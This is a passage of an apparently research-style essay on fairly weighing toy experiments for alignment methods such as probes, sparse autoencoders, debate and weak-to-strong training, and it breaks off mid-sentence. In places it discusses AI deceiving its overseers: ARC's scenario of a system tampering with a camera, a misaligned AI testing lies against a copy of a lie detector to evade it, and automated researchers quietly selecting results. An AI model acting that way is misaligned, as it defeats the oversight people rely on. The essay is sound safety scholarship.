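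How much to discount results from AI judges depends on the task. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate improved the accuracy of both human and AI judges by 28 points over answering without help. Neither could have known the answers in advance, since the story was hidden from them. Models may be reasonable substitutes for people under that condition, but bad ones when they have already learned the answers. In most tasks where nothing is hidden, models have already learned at least some of the answers, so both successes and failures on those tasks should be discounted more.

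The discount also applies only if people will do the judging. Irving and colleagues expected human time to be too expensive, and proposed training models to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. An AI judge is then part of the intended use, so when debate makes one less accurate, as it did with Gemma, the failure can't be excused on the grounds that a person would have judged better.

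## When unequal treatment is justified

Treating favourable and unfavourable toy results differently can be fair, but only if people say which way they think the experiment misleads. When a result is unfavourable, supporters of the method usually argue that researchers applied it badly. Critics argue that nobody has seen the unsuccessful attempts, or that a method meant to withstand a hostile AI can't be allowed even one failure. Either side can argue that a result is good enough evidence for one decision but not another.

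### When people apply a method badly

Nobody knows the best settings for a new method, so it may fail where a more skilled attempt would have succeeded, for example because a probe reads the wrong layer or training stops too early. This has happened with lie detectors, where larger probes detected lies that single-layer probes had missed.

Let e be the chance that an attempt was competent, and suppose an incompetent attempt always fails. The chance of a toy positive is then es if the method works in the target and ef if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for a positive is still es/ef = s/f, but the ratio for a negative becomes (1 − es)/(1 − ef), which gets closer to 1 as e falls.

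On the easy toy described earlier, with s = 0.95 and f = 0.60, a failure lowers a 30% belief in the method to 5% if the attempt was certainly competent, to 12% if there is a 90% chance that it was, and to 24% if the chance is 50%. A success raises the belief to 40% in all three cases. Under-elicitation therefore justifies discounting failures but not successes, as long as incompetence never produces a success.

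Most experiments compare a method with a rival, and the method looks better if the rival is badly tuned. Anthropic's agents worked on weak-to-strong generalization for longer in total than the researchers had spent tuning the existing methods, which may explain some of the agents' lead.

More seriously, a supporter can blame the experimenter's technique after any failure, since no experimenter can try every setting. With e at 0.1, a failure on the easy toy lowers a 30% belief only to 29%. But anyone who sets e that low must have expected even a working method to fail this test more than 90% of the time, and supporters seldom say so before the experiment.

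Psychologists have tested whether poor design explains failed replications. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) re-examined ten attempts to replicate published findings. Nine of those attempts had found no statistically significant effect. Researchers from the original studies had raised concerns about all ten replication designs before anyone collected data. The team revised the designs, had experts review them in advance, and ran both the old and new versions in several laboratories. If poor design had caused the failures, the new versions should have found larger effects. The median correlation was 0.05 with the new designs and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

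These replications were among the most likely to have had faulty designs, so the excuse found little support even where it should have found the most. It could still be right in AI, where better technique has sometimes made a failed method work. But AI researchers could copy the procedure. Before a test, a method's supporters would state which model, how much training and what range of settings would make the test fair, and agree that a failure under those conditions would count. Researchers would run the old version of the test alongside the new one to check whether the changes made any difference.

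If nobody agreed on conditions beforehand, a supporter can still name a specific fault and correct it. Wen and colleagues named one when they blamed their unsuccessful production trial on elicitation. They also describe how an AI agent can both find a fault and correct it. If a method scores badly because training became unstable, the agent can find the cause in the training log, change the settings and run it again. A search based only on final scores might abandon the idea.

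### The best of ten tries

Extra tuning gives a method a fairer chance, but it also gives researchers more results to choose from. Suppose they run ten versions of an experiment and report only one that succeeds. On the hard toy, with s = 0.40 and f = 0.05, a single success has a likelihood ratio of 8. If the ten tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

- 1 − 0.60¹⁰ ≈ 0.994 if the method works in the target
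- 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.401 if it doesn't

The ratio is now 0.994/0.401, or about 2.5, so the reported success raises a 30% belief to about 51% instead of 77%. If all ten tries had failed, the belief should have fallen to about 0.4%, but researchers are much less likely to publish that outcome.

Even if every team reports its result faithfully, readers can be misled if they hear only about the successful one. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) calculates this effect for separate teams working on one question. In its example, a positive study makes it about 12 times as probable that a particular gene variant is associated with schizophrenia. If ten teams each run the study and at least one reports an association, the paper's formula gives an increase of only about 2.5 times. (The paper prints 1.5, which doesn't match the formula.)

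AI companies have tested many versions and published the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, let a few favoured companies test several models privately and submit only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

In practice, ten tries are seldom independent, because versions of one experiment tend to succeed or fail together. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that, for rankings, 27 variants can need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the variants are. If the ten tries on the hard toy were equivalent to five independent ones, the likelihood ratio would be about 4 instead of 2.5.

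A critic who tries ten distractions and reports only the one that broke a probe is also selecting results. On the easy toy, the numbers exactly mirror those for a selected success, and the reported failure lowers a 30% belief to about 15% instead of 5%. Ioannidis points out that negative results may become attractive to publish once another team has published a positive one.

So this argument helps critics only if successes have more unreported attempts behind them than failures do. That is probably true of a new method, since few people want to read that an unknown idea didn't work. Ioannidis knew of no good large-scale evidence on how often bias against true findings occurs, but thought it was probably less common than bias in favour of false ones. Once a method is well known, a refutation is easy to publish, so there is less reason to presume that successes have more unreported attempts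 behind them.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by reporting the number of tries and testing the winner on something new. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that reduce problems such as deception. The researchers acknowledge that the agents' best score is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150. To test whether the methods generalized, they picked one of the leading methods using a benchmark the agents had never seen, then tested it in simulated conversations that had played no part in the choice. The agents also had to describe each method in a document that nobody could change after seeing the result.

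Automation may make attempts easier to count. Wen and colleagues note that human researchers typically publish only what worked, whereas the logs of their own agents record every failed attempt. But an automated researcher may select its results without anyone noticing. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a way to check for this, using candidate results that rank in the opposite order on the test data from their order on the training and validation data. If a system keeps choosing the candidates with the best test scores, it is using the test data to select its results.

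### When one counterexample is enough

A critic who reports only the strangest case out of a hundred exaggerates how often a method fails. For some purposes that doesn't matter, because the critic only has to show that a failure is possible.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory, adopted this standard in 2021. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. It predicts what a security camera will show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the misleading video correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out that the diamond is gone. The problem is to train an additional part of the system, the "reporter", to say so.

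Christiano and colleagues approach this as a game between a builder and a breaker:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. The first is to train the reporter on questions that are easy enough for people to be sure of the answers.
2. The breaker describes a case in which the strategy might fail. Here the system and its overseers understand the world through different sets of concepts.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that case, one that translates what the system knows into human concepts.
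4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. This one works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer. The two reporters agree on every easy question, so the training data don't favour either.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's case is implausible. If that fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

In the next round, the builder has one person operate the vault while trying to fool another, and trains the reporter on the operator's answers. A reporter that imitates an observer will now make mistakes. The breaker then proposes a reporter that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a human could think of. This reporter would pass the training but still miss tampering that depended on physics unknown to any human.

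Christiano and colleagues accept that real AI systems will be messier than the ones in their examples. But they say the strategy must not fail if a system did work that way, "regardless of how likely that is". They worry that a method which works on AI of roughly human ability could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another.

The breaker's failure story must involve a system that understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a failure story in which an AI simulates the world atom by atom. The story was inconsistent because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. A more complicated version seemed to avoid this problem.

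By this standard, CCS's failure when "Banana" is added to reviews counts against it whether or not any real review ends that way, while a success shows only that CCS worked in one case. Critics can therefore give a contrived failure far more weight than a success in an equally contrived setting. But the builder's first strategy also fails this standard, and it resembles training a probe on easy labelled questions, so critics of CCS can't use the standard to recommend such probes instead.

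Judging a method only by its worst case can mean wrongly rejecting a useful one, as the simplex method shows. This algorithm solves linear programming problems, such as finding the cheapest way to meet a set of orders. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed artificial problems on which its running time grows exponentially. But as Roughgarden (2020) recounts in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, it routinely solves real problems with millions of variables. The first algorithm with a good worst-case guarantee was too slow in practice to compete with it. According to *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025), the simplex method is still an essential part of all linear programming software.

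Worst-case analysis can also fail to distinguish good methods from bad ones. Roughgarden's example is the rule a computer uses to decide which data to remove from its fast memory. For every deterministic rule, some sequence of requests makes it fail on every request, although some rules work much better than others in practice. ARC reported a similar situation in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. It could describe a failure for every training strategy it had thought of, but those failures might or might not come up in practice.

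Roughgarden calls the worst-case view of data "rather paranoid" outside security applications, an exception that is important in AI alignment. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes between two situations that researchers often confuse. A misaligned AI may search for any gap in its overseers' defences, so removing most of the gaps achieves little. The process that trains an AI isn't trying to harm anyone, so what matters about the dangerous models it might produce is "how common they are, not whether they exist at all".

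Suppose a lie detector misses one lie in a thousand when the lies are told without regard to the detector. It may still catch almost none of the lies told by an AI that can try them out on a copy of the detector and use one that gets through. So whether "Banana" is a fair test of CCS depends partly on who writes the text. People who write film reviews aren't trying to confuse a probe, so a defender of CCS can reasonably ask how often a comparable distraction occurs by accident. But an AI trying to avoid detection might add one deliberately.

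A standard can fall between the worst case and the average case. *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* explains the success of the simplex method by measuring its performance after small random changes to any problem, even the worst one. Contrived problems that are hard for the method stop being hard after these changes. Researchers can test an unfavourable toy result in the same way, by checking whether the failure persists when they change the wording or make the distraction less conspicuous.

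In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher describes part of ARC's current work, a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train it until the estimate is acceptably low. The researcher accepts using samples to learn what kinds of request people make, because nature hasn't been optimized to fool anyone. But good behaviour on a sample isn't enough to trust the model, because training may have optimized its weights to fool people.

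### Funding, relying on and abandoning a method

Two people can agree about what a toy result shows and still disagree about what to do next. Following Larry Laudan, philosophers of science distinguish between accepting a theory and pursuing it. *Rationally warranted promise* analyses pursuit in economic terms. Nyrup's thesis on pursuit asks whether reasons to pursue a theory are just weak reasons to accept it. They must be more than that, because the cost of the research also matters. A cheap test of an unlikely idea may be more worth running than an expensive test of a likely one.

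How likely a method must be to work depends on the decision being made. If h is the probability that the method works in the target, using it is worthwhile when h × gain is greater than (1 − h) × loss, so h must be above loss/(gain + loss). If people rely on the method alone, and the loss from failure would be 49 times the gain from success, h must be above 98%. If they use it as one extra alarm among several, and the gain and loss are about equal, h only has to be above about 50%. Research uses the same resources whether or not the method works, so if success would be worth 50 times those resources, the research is worthwhile whenever h is above 2%.

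The table applies these thresholds to the easy and hard toys, starting from a 30% belief in the method.

| Toy result | New belief | Fund more research? | Use as an extra alarm? | Rely on it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the hard toy | 77% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Success on the easy toy | 40% | Yes | No | No |
| Failure on the hard toy | 21% | Yes | No | No |
| Failure on the easy toy | 5% | Yes | No | No |

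With these figures, no single toy result justifies either relying solely on a method or abandoning it. A supporter who wants to continue the research and a critic who opposes deployment may both be right, and neither has to dismiss the other's evidence. The results still change the probability by the full amount.

This reasoning can easily become an excuse. A supporter may cite a success as a reason to start using a lie detector, then respond to a failure by saying that more research is needed, which switches the question from whether to use the method to whether to study it. A critic makes a similar switch by arguing that research should stop because the method isn't safe to rely on. Since almost any idea can pass a 2% threshold, supporters could also ask for more money indefinitely. Budgets are limited, so decisions about funding research have to consider what the same people could have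 achieved with another method. Google DeepMind's team made this kind of judgement when it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Repeated failures should eventually end the funding, and how soon depends on the kind of toy. If the tests are independent, it takes two failures on the easy toy, or seven on the hard one, to bring a 30% belief below 2%. A funder who knows only that the experiments were toys can't tell which number to use.

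## What would show a double standard

Researchers can have good reasons for giving a toy success more weight than a toy failure, so unequal treatment doesn't by itself show that anyone has been unfair. A fair charge of double standards has to meet four conditions:

1. The same person or team relied on the toy positive and dismissed the toy negative.
2. Both settings have the feature that this person complained about.
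3. The person gave no reason why that feature would matter in one direction only.
4. The person used the positive to support a claim that the same discount would remove.

The fourth condition keeps people who made only modest claims from being accused of a double standard. Suppose a researcher reports that a probe for truth worked on film reviews, and concludes only that the idea is worth studying. If the researcher later dismisses a failure because it used film reviews, the same objection hardly weakens the earlier conclusion, since an idea needs only a small chance of success to be worth studying. It would, however, remove most of the support for a claim that the probe could catch a lying superhuman AI.

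A critic would also show a double standard by relying on a toy failure while dismissing a toy success from a setting with the same feature.

### Blaming "proponents"

The commonest mistake is to join one researcher's enthusiasm to another's dismissal and attribute both to a method's "proponents".

Suppose Ana thinks toy experiments are informative and Ben thinks they show almost nothing. When a new probe succeeds in a toy setting, Ana writes an enthusiastic post. Ben likes the probe for theoretical reasons but writes nothing. When the probe fails in a similar setting, Ana loses interest and Ben writes that the test was only a toy. Ana and Ben have each been consistent, but someone who finds the two posts will think the community trusts toy experiments when they succeed and dismisses them when they fail. This happens because Ana had a reason to write only after the success and Ben only after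 the failure.

Conmy and Nanda reported that sparse autoencoders succeeded with the concept of anger, and Peng, Movva and colleagues argued against using the method on known concepts. This would show a double standard only if Peng and colleagues had themselves relied on successes like the one with anger. Here too, grouping the two teams as "proponents" could easily make it look as if the same people accept tests on known concepts only when the method passes.

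*Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998), a review of psychological research, gives further reasons to be slow to accuse people of bias. If two people judge a study differently, that doesn't show which one is biased, and both may be wrong. People in a dispute also tend to see their own view as objective and their opponents' view as ideological, so each side overestimates how far apart they are. MacCoun was surprised by surveys showing that most scientists sponsored by tobacco companies accepted that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer.

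A group can still have a double standard even when nobody can prove that any one member has one. To test for it, researchers can write two versions of a study that differ only in the result, and randomly assign each reader one of them. The two sets of readers will be alike on average, so a difference in their ratings must come from the result or from chance. The first condition is unnecessary here because nobody has to make both judgements.

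### Identical methods, different results

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, used this design on 75 reviewers for a journal of behaviourist psychology, 67 of whom returned a review. The reviewers read a short manuscript about a fictitious experiment that tested whether children who won toys for solving puzzles would lose interest in puzzles once the rewards stopped. Behaviourists favoured rewards and mostly denied that this would happen.

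Every reviewer read the same introduction and description of the methods. Some saw results that favoured rewards. For others, Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves in the graph, so that the results counted against rewards. Another group saw no results.

| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | Results favouring rewards | No results | Results against rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
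| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

Reviewers who saw no results were about as generous as those who saw welcome ones, at least in the last two rows. This suggests that the bias came mainly from marking down unwelcome results. Two more groups read manuscripts with ambiguous results and mostly rejected them, whichever way the results were interpreted.

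The manuscript also accidentally gave the number of children as eight, which made the division into groups that it described impossible. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers with welcome results (25%) noticed the error, compared with 10 of the 14 with unwelcome results (71.4%). The reviewers who objected to it were right. An objection to a toy negative can likewise be correct and still be part of a double standard, if nobody looked for the same fault in the toy positive.

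Emerson and colleagues found the same pattern in medicine, in a larger experiment published in 2010. They randomly assigned 238 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals to one of two versions of a fabricated clinical trial, and 210 returned reviews. One version reported a difference between treatments, the other reported none, and both contained planted errors.

| | Difference found | No difference found |
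|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recommending publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average number of errors detected | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the identical methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |

The reviewers in this trial may have preferred positive findings in general, whereas Mahoney's reviewers preferred findings that suited their theory. In disputes about alignment methods, these two preferences can conflict. A refutation of a well-known method is unfavourable to the method but is also striking, so a reviewer who likes striking findings might judge it too leniently.

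In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave two invented studies to each of 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. One study found that executions deter murder, and the other found that they don't. One compared neighbouring states, and the other compared murder rates before and after a state adopted the death penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which result among the students, so neither result had the better method overall.

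The students rated how well the researchers had done each study, from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the one that found none −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. The students' written comments also changed with the result. When the comparison of states found deterrence, one supporter praised the careful selection of states. When it found none, another complained that the selection had too many flaws.

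Koehler (1993) extended this work to scientists. In one experiment, Koehler gave participants weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them studies of varying quality. Participants gave higher ratings to studies that agreed with their new beliefs, especially if the beliefs were strong. Because Koehler had supplied the beliefs, this suggests that the beliefs themselves cause the bias.

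*Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post, describes the second experiment. Koehler sent a questionnaire about a hypothetical telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied. The questionnaire described the experiment as either well or badly designed, with either positive or negative results. Both groups preferred studies that agreed with them. The sceptics' preference was somewhat stronger, though the difference was only marginally significant.

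Koehler also found that the bias was larger for general judgements than for specific, analytical ones. "It's only a toy" is a very general judgement, so asking someone to name the disanalogy may reduce the bias as well as make the objection easier to check.

### What has held up

Later studies have mostly confirmed that people give higher ratings to evidence they agree with. In 1998, MacCoun considered the support for this strong, although the effect was hard to reproduce in people with moderate views. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the 1979 experiment with 118 people and got very similar results. Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the favourable study 3.24 points higher than that of the unfavourable one, compared with 3.1 points in 1979. Opponents rated the unfavourable study 2.81 points higher, compared with 1.8 points in 1979.

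The more famous conclusion of the 1979 experiment has held up less well. Lord and colleagues reported that mixed evidence made both sides more extreme, but they relied on the students' own accounts of how their opinions had changed, and every student saw both studies. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence they had read. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* concludes that mixed evidence sometimes makes people more extreme, but not often.

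People may criticize a study and still learn from it. A researcher who publicly calls an unfavourable result a toy may privately have become less confident in the method. A dismissive comment doesn't show that someone ignored a result, because it doesn't reveal what they believed before and after seeing it.

The size of the bias also varies. *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, by the blogger Neuroskeptic, describes an experiment in which Elson, Huff and Utz added a fictitious abstract to the real submissions to a psychology conference. The 127 reviewers scored it about one point higher out of ten when it reported a statistically significant result. The organizers thought this probably hadn't affected which papers they accepted. But the abstract was at most 300 words long, and the reviewers may have been unusually aware of the bias.

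*The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2022) described hypothetical studies to 480 economists and randomly varied whether the main effect was large or close to zero. The economists rated studies with near-zero effects 0.37 standard deviations lower in quality and thought them 14 percentage points less likely to be published. Journal editors showed about as much bias as doctoral students, so experience doesn't seem to reduce the bias. But only 3.4% of the economists invited took part.

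Perhaps the most encouraging evidence comes from a study that recorded psychologists' beliefs about various effects before and after four large replication projects. The psychologists changed their minds as much as they had predicted they would, though less than they should have according to a Bayesian model that assumed they trusted the results. There was no sign that they became more critical of a replication when it went against what they already believed.

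Psychologists, doctors and economists have all shown some bias in these studies, so it is plausible that some alignment researchers judge toy results unfairly. But none of the studies tested alignment researchers, so they cannot show that any particular researcher has done so, or whether supporters or critics do it more.

### When suspicion of a surprising result is rational

If a school experiment appears to show that energy is not conserved, the teacher should suspect the equipment. People who rate a surprising study lower may be reasoning the same way.

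Suppose someone is 95% sure that a method works. They think there is an 80% chance that a test of it is sound, in which case it always gives the right answer, and that otherwise it's no better than a coin toss. A positive result raises the probability that the test was sound to 88%. A negative result lowers it to 29%, because an unsound test is now the more likely explanation. This person therefore has good reason to trust the test more when the result supports their view, even if nothing else about the test has changed.

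However, their confidence in the method should fall from 95% to 68% after the negative result. The likelihood ratio is 9 for a positive result and 1/9 for a negative one, so the two are equally strong evidence. Strong prior evidence can justify doubting the test and still thinking the method probably works, but it can't justify leaving their confidence unchanged.

MacCoun similarly argues that people with different prior beliefs can reasonably reach different conclusions from the same study, and that someone who considers one kind of mistake especially serious can demand more proof before acting. But he says the seriousness of a mistake doesn't justify a different estimate of how strongly the same data support a hypothesis.

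Rational suspicion could explain part of Mahoney's result, including the extra attention to errors, but it can't easily explain what Chopra and colleagues found. In some versions, they added a forecast by experts. A null result should look less suspicious if experts expected it, but such a forecast didn't reduce the penalty. A forecast of a large effect made a null result seem another 6.3 points less likely to be published, without making the study seem any worse. In a second experiment, doctoral students and early-career researchers mistakenly thought that null results were much less precise, although the stated margin of error was the same.

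In alignment, the defence also depends on where the prior confidence came from. Physicists have a huge amount of independent evidence that energy is conserved, but most of the evidence for a new alignment method before its first failure may come from successes in toy experiments. If supporters' objection to the failure would also weaken those successes, they can't use the successes at full strength to explain the failure away.

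MacCoun also describes a remedy that Lord and colleagues tested in 1985. Asking people how they would have judged the same study if it had reached the opposite result eliminated the effect, while telling them to be unbiased didn't help. Anyone tempted to dismiss a negative result from a toy experiment can ask themselves the same question in a minute.

### The four methods

The table applies the conditions to one judgement about each method. "Yes" means that the judgement meets the condition, so a charge of a double standard requires "yes" in every column. "Not shown" means that the published statements about that judgement don't settle the point, not that no such statement exists.

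| Judgement | Same people made both | Shared feature | No one-way reason | Claim would fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing: dismissing the banana test | Not shown | Film reviews yes, added words no | Not shown | No |
| Sparse dictionaries: Korznikov and colleagues on synthetic data | Yes | Yes | Weak reason given | Partly |
| Weak-to-strong: Wen, Qiu and colleagues on the production trial | Yes | Not shown | No | No |
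| Debate: Kenton and colleagues on tasks with nothing hidden | Yes | Yes | No | Not shown |

Anyone accusing supporters of CCS of a double standard would need to name a real one who dismissed the banana test as a toy. Burns is the obvious candidate, but the CCS paper came out before the banana test, and Burns had been careful not to claim much for its experiments. Burns could discount experiments on film reviews without giving up that modest position.

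When Burns's later papers use the word "toy", they apply it to earlier work that favoured a method, including CCS and the original proposal for debate. This is some evidence that researchers don't reserve the label for unfavourable results, although in both cases the later papers were introducing a replacement.

Korznikov and colleagues, who criticise sparse autoencoders, come closest to meeting all four conditions. They discounted TopK's success on synthetic data but not the other designs' failures there, and gave only a weak reason for the difference. If they discounted both, they would lose one of their arguments but keep the comparisons with partly random dictionaries, which used a real language model.

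Some supporters of sparse dictionaries have been stricter with themselves than the symmetric standard requires. Sharkey and colleagues suggested that their own successful synthetic test might have been too easy, and Google DeepMind's team published its negative results after investing heavily in the method.

The two remaining charges fail because the researchers in each case gave a reason that explains poor results without casting doubt on good ones. Wen, Qiu and colleagues blamed poor elicitation, which normally produces only failures, and they had already limited their claims about the high scores by warning about transfer to larger models. Kenton and colleagues pointed to the lack of training for debaters and judges, a handicap that also makes debate's successes more impressive. Both reasons could turn out to be wrong. If better elicitation or training made no difference and the researchers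 kept using the same explanation, the charge would become much stronger.

A randomized experiment could test alignment researchers as a group. Half would read a paper in which a method passes a toy test, and half would read the same paper with the result reversed. They would estimate the probability that the method works in the target before and after reading the paper, then rate how realistic the test was. If the bias were as large as the one in economists' ratings of quality, the experiment would need about 113 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A difference in ratings could reflect rational suspicion, so the organizers would also have to compare how far the two results moved people's estimates. The organizers should also ask participants for s and f, preferably before anyone sees the result, because a fair reader need not give a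 success and a failure equal weight.

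## Checking whether small-scale results carry over

Asking researchers for s and f would show what they expect from a toy test, but not whether they are right. Checking their estimates would require knowing how methods perform in the target setting, and researchers who already knew that wouldn't need the toy test.

### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in a book that Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. It arises whenever researchers test a chemical on animals because testing it on people would be unethical. Animals are a good guide to the effects on people only if the chemical affects both in much the same way, which seems to be what the researchers are trying to find out.

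One response, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that results carry over unless there is a known reason why they shouldn't. Trott points out that this can make people more confident the less they know, because they can name fewer differences between the two settings. The opposite assumption, that nothing carries over until someone proves the settings alike, is no better, since anyone could then dismiss a result by remaining ignorant. Each assumption sounds reasonable by itself, so it's easy to apply one to toy successes and the other to toy failures without noticing.

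Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers divide a process into stages, work out where a difference between animals and people is likely and would matter, and compare only those stages. For example, aflatoxins, which are poisons made by moulds, cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. The body processes aflatoxins in two phases. The first is similar in all three species, though faster in mice. In the second, mice detoxify the products very effectively, while rats and people do not. Rats are therefore the better guide to the effect on people, and researchers could establish this without deliberately exposing anyone to the poison.

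The rat result is like a positive result from a toy experiment, and the mouse result is like a negative one. Discounting only the mouse result was fair because researchers had found a relevant difference in the mice that the rats didn't share. Aflatoxins also attached to DNA less often in rats than in human cells, so the effect in people may be at least as large as in rats. Trott cautions that the gap between rats and human cells could arise because the human cells were in a laboratory dish and the rat cells were in living animals.

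Debate suits this approach because it also works in stages. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends auditing both stages before using debate on a new kind of problem.

Researchers can audit the judge in the target setting without knowing any correct answers. For example, if a critic claims that a computer program fails on a certain input, researchers can check whether the judge worked through that input. To audit the critic, however, they need to know which programs are faulty. They could plant faults in programs they trust and count how many the critic finds, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Process tracing therefore doesn't remove the circularity, but it confines the problem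 to auditing the critic. Researchers might also have used it to anticipate the weak-to-strong method's failure on Claude Sonnet 4, since they can measure how clear a model's preferences are without knowing whether those preferences are right.

Which stages matter depends on what people want to carry over. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes moving probes from a language model with 7 billion parameters to one with 3 billion, using a learned map between the two models' activations. With a map based on 5,000 film reviews, a sentiment probe reached an AUROC of 0.966 on the smaller model, but probes for toxic language and for attempts to get round a model's safety training reached only 0.52 to 0.60, barely above chance. Moving these safety probes required a map based on safety-related text.

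### An irrelevant sentence

Researchers can also check whether a lesson survives a move from one stand-in to another. In July 2026, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried three such moves. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on example answers.)

The first lesson, from Anthropic's alignment training, is that a model generalizes a behaviour better if the training text also gives the reason for it. To test this in a toy setting, de la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box. They then asked it about other subjects, such as what gift to buy, and counted how often it still used a box.

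| Sentence added to each training answer | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| A remark that the question is one of a larger set | 62.5% |
| All the irrelevant sentences they tried | 21.5% to 62.5% |

Stating the reason added 84 percentage points, but an irrelevant sentence could add as many as 52, and de la Fuente and Conmy say they have no explanation for this. A critic shouldn't quote the 62.5% alone, because it is the highest of several tries. The real reason still beat every irrelevant sentence by at least 32 points, so its content does seem to matter, though less than the 84-point increase alone would suggest.

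The same kind of control can be used to check failures. Canavan and colleagues found that a character's stated opinion misled several methods. They also tried adding punctuation, which did much less damage, so the methods were not failing because of just any change to the text. Random baselines are a similar control for sparse dictionaries.

De la Fuente and Conmy's other two lessons were warnings from research on model organisms, which are deliberately altered models. They tested both warnings on a published method of alignment training, using a model with 32 billion parameters.

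One warning was that fine-tuning a model on text written by a different model can damage its abilities. The alignment training used answers written by Claude, and it had lowered the model's score on a test of difficult science questions. Mixing in the model's own answers to unrelated questions recovered most of the loss and preserved the intended behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy correctly predicted that another Claude model's answers to those unrelated questions would not restore the score.

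The other warning was that harmless later training can erase a behaviour. At the worst point, the aligned model had lost 88% of the improvement in its behaviour, compared with 39% for a version that had been through an extra stage of training. Each figure comes from a single run.

So two unfavourable lessons from artificial models carried over to a more realistic setting. Anyone who dismissed them because the model organisms were contrived would have missed a loss of ability that the alignment method's developers had not reported. De la Fuente and Conmy concede that perhaps none of their results is very surprising, but they argue that a lesson is safe to rely on only after people have confirmed it in several settings.

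### Moving methods to larger models

Chen and colleagues tested transfer to larger models for ten problems, including deception, flattery of users and leaks of private information. Their AI agents developed training methods on models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each problem, the researchers applied their chosen method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and it still worked.

These jumps are modest. Even 4.7 times the largest of the original models would be only about 33 billion parameters. The evidence that Upadhyay and colleagues give for reliable transfer also covers smaller jumps than their proposal requires. In the experiments they describe, the largest jump across which an intervention still worked was eightfold, from 1 billion parameters to 8 billion, but the analog models they propose would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the commercial models they represent.

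Chen and colleagues also tested only successful methods on a larger model, one for each problem, so the result doesn't show how many good methods the agents had rejected because of results on small models. Testing some of the failures as well would let researchers measure s and f instead of guessing them.

Suppose they take ten methods that passed on a small model and ten that failed, and try them all on a larger one. Seven of the ten that passed work there, and so do two of the ten that failed. Of the nine methods that work on the larger model, seven had passed the small test, so s is 7/9, or 0.78. Of the eleven that don't work, three had passed, so f is 3/11, or 0.27. If someone gives a new method a 30% chance of working on the larger model, a success on the small one would raise that to about 55%, and a failure would lower it to about 12%. Twenty methods are too few for precise estimates,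 and the larger model is only a stand-in, but both sides would have to use the same numbers.

In a related trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set closed 65% of the gap between the early version's safety score and a perfect one, compared with 72% for the released model.

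This is impressive, especially as the winning set had only about 2,400 examples, but it is a different kind of evidence. Sonnet developed its training data on the large model itself, so nothing had to carry over from a small one. It was also trying to raise its score on Petri, the tool whose simulated conversations were an independent test in the main experiments, and the 65% is its best Petri score.

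Chen and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks and simulated conversations are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that their findings may not extend to research whose results are hard to check. They measured the models' abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so the methods may have damaged other abilities. Anthropic's summary adds that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is a concern given how much de la Fuente and Conmy's aligned model lost.

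### Measuring the effect of scale

A correction might also work on every model tested and still become too expensive as models grow. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes to measure this with a simple formula:

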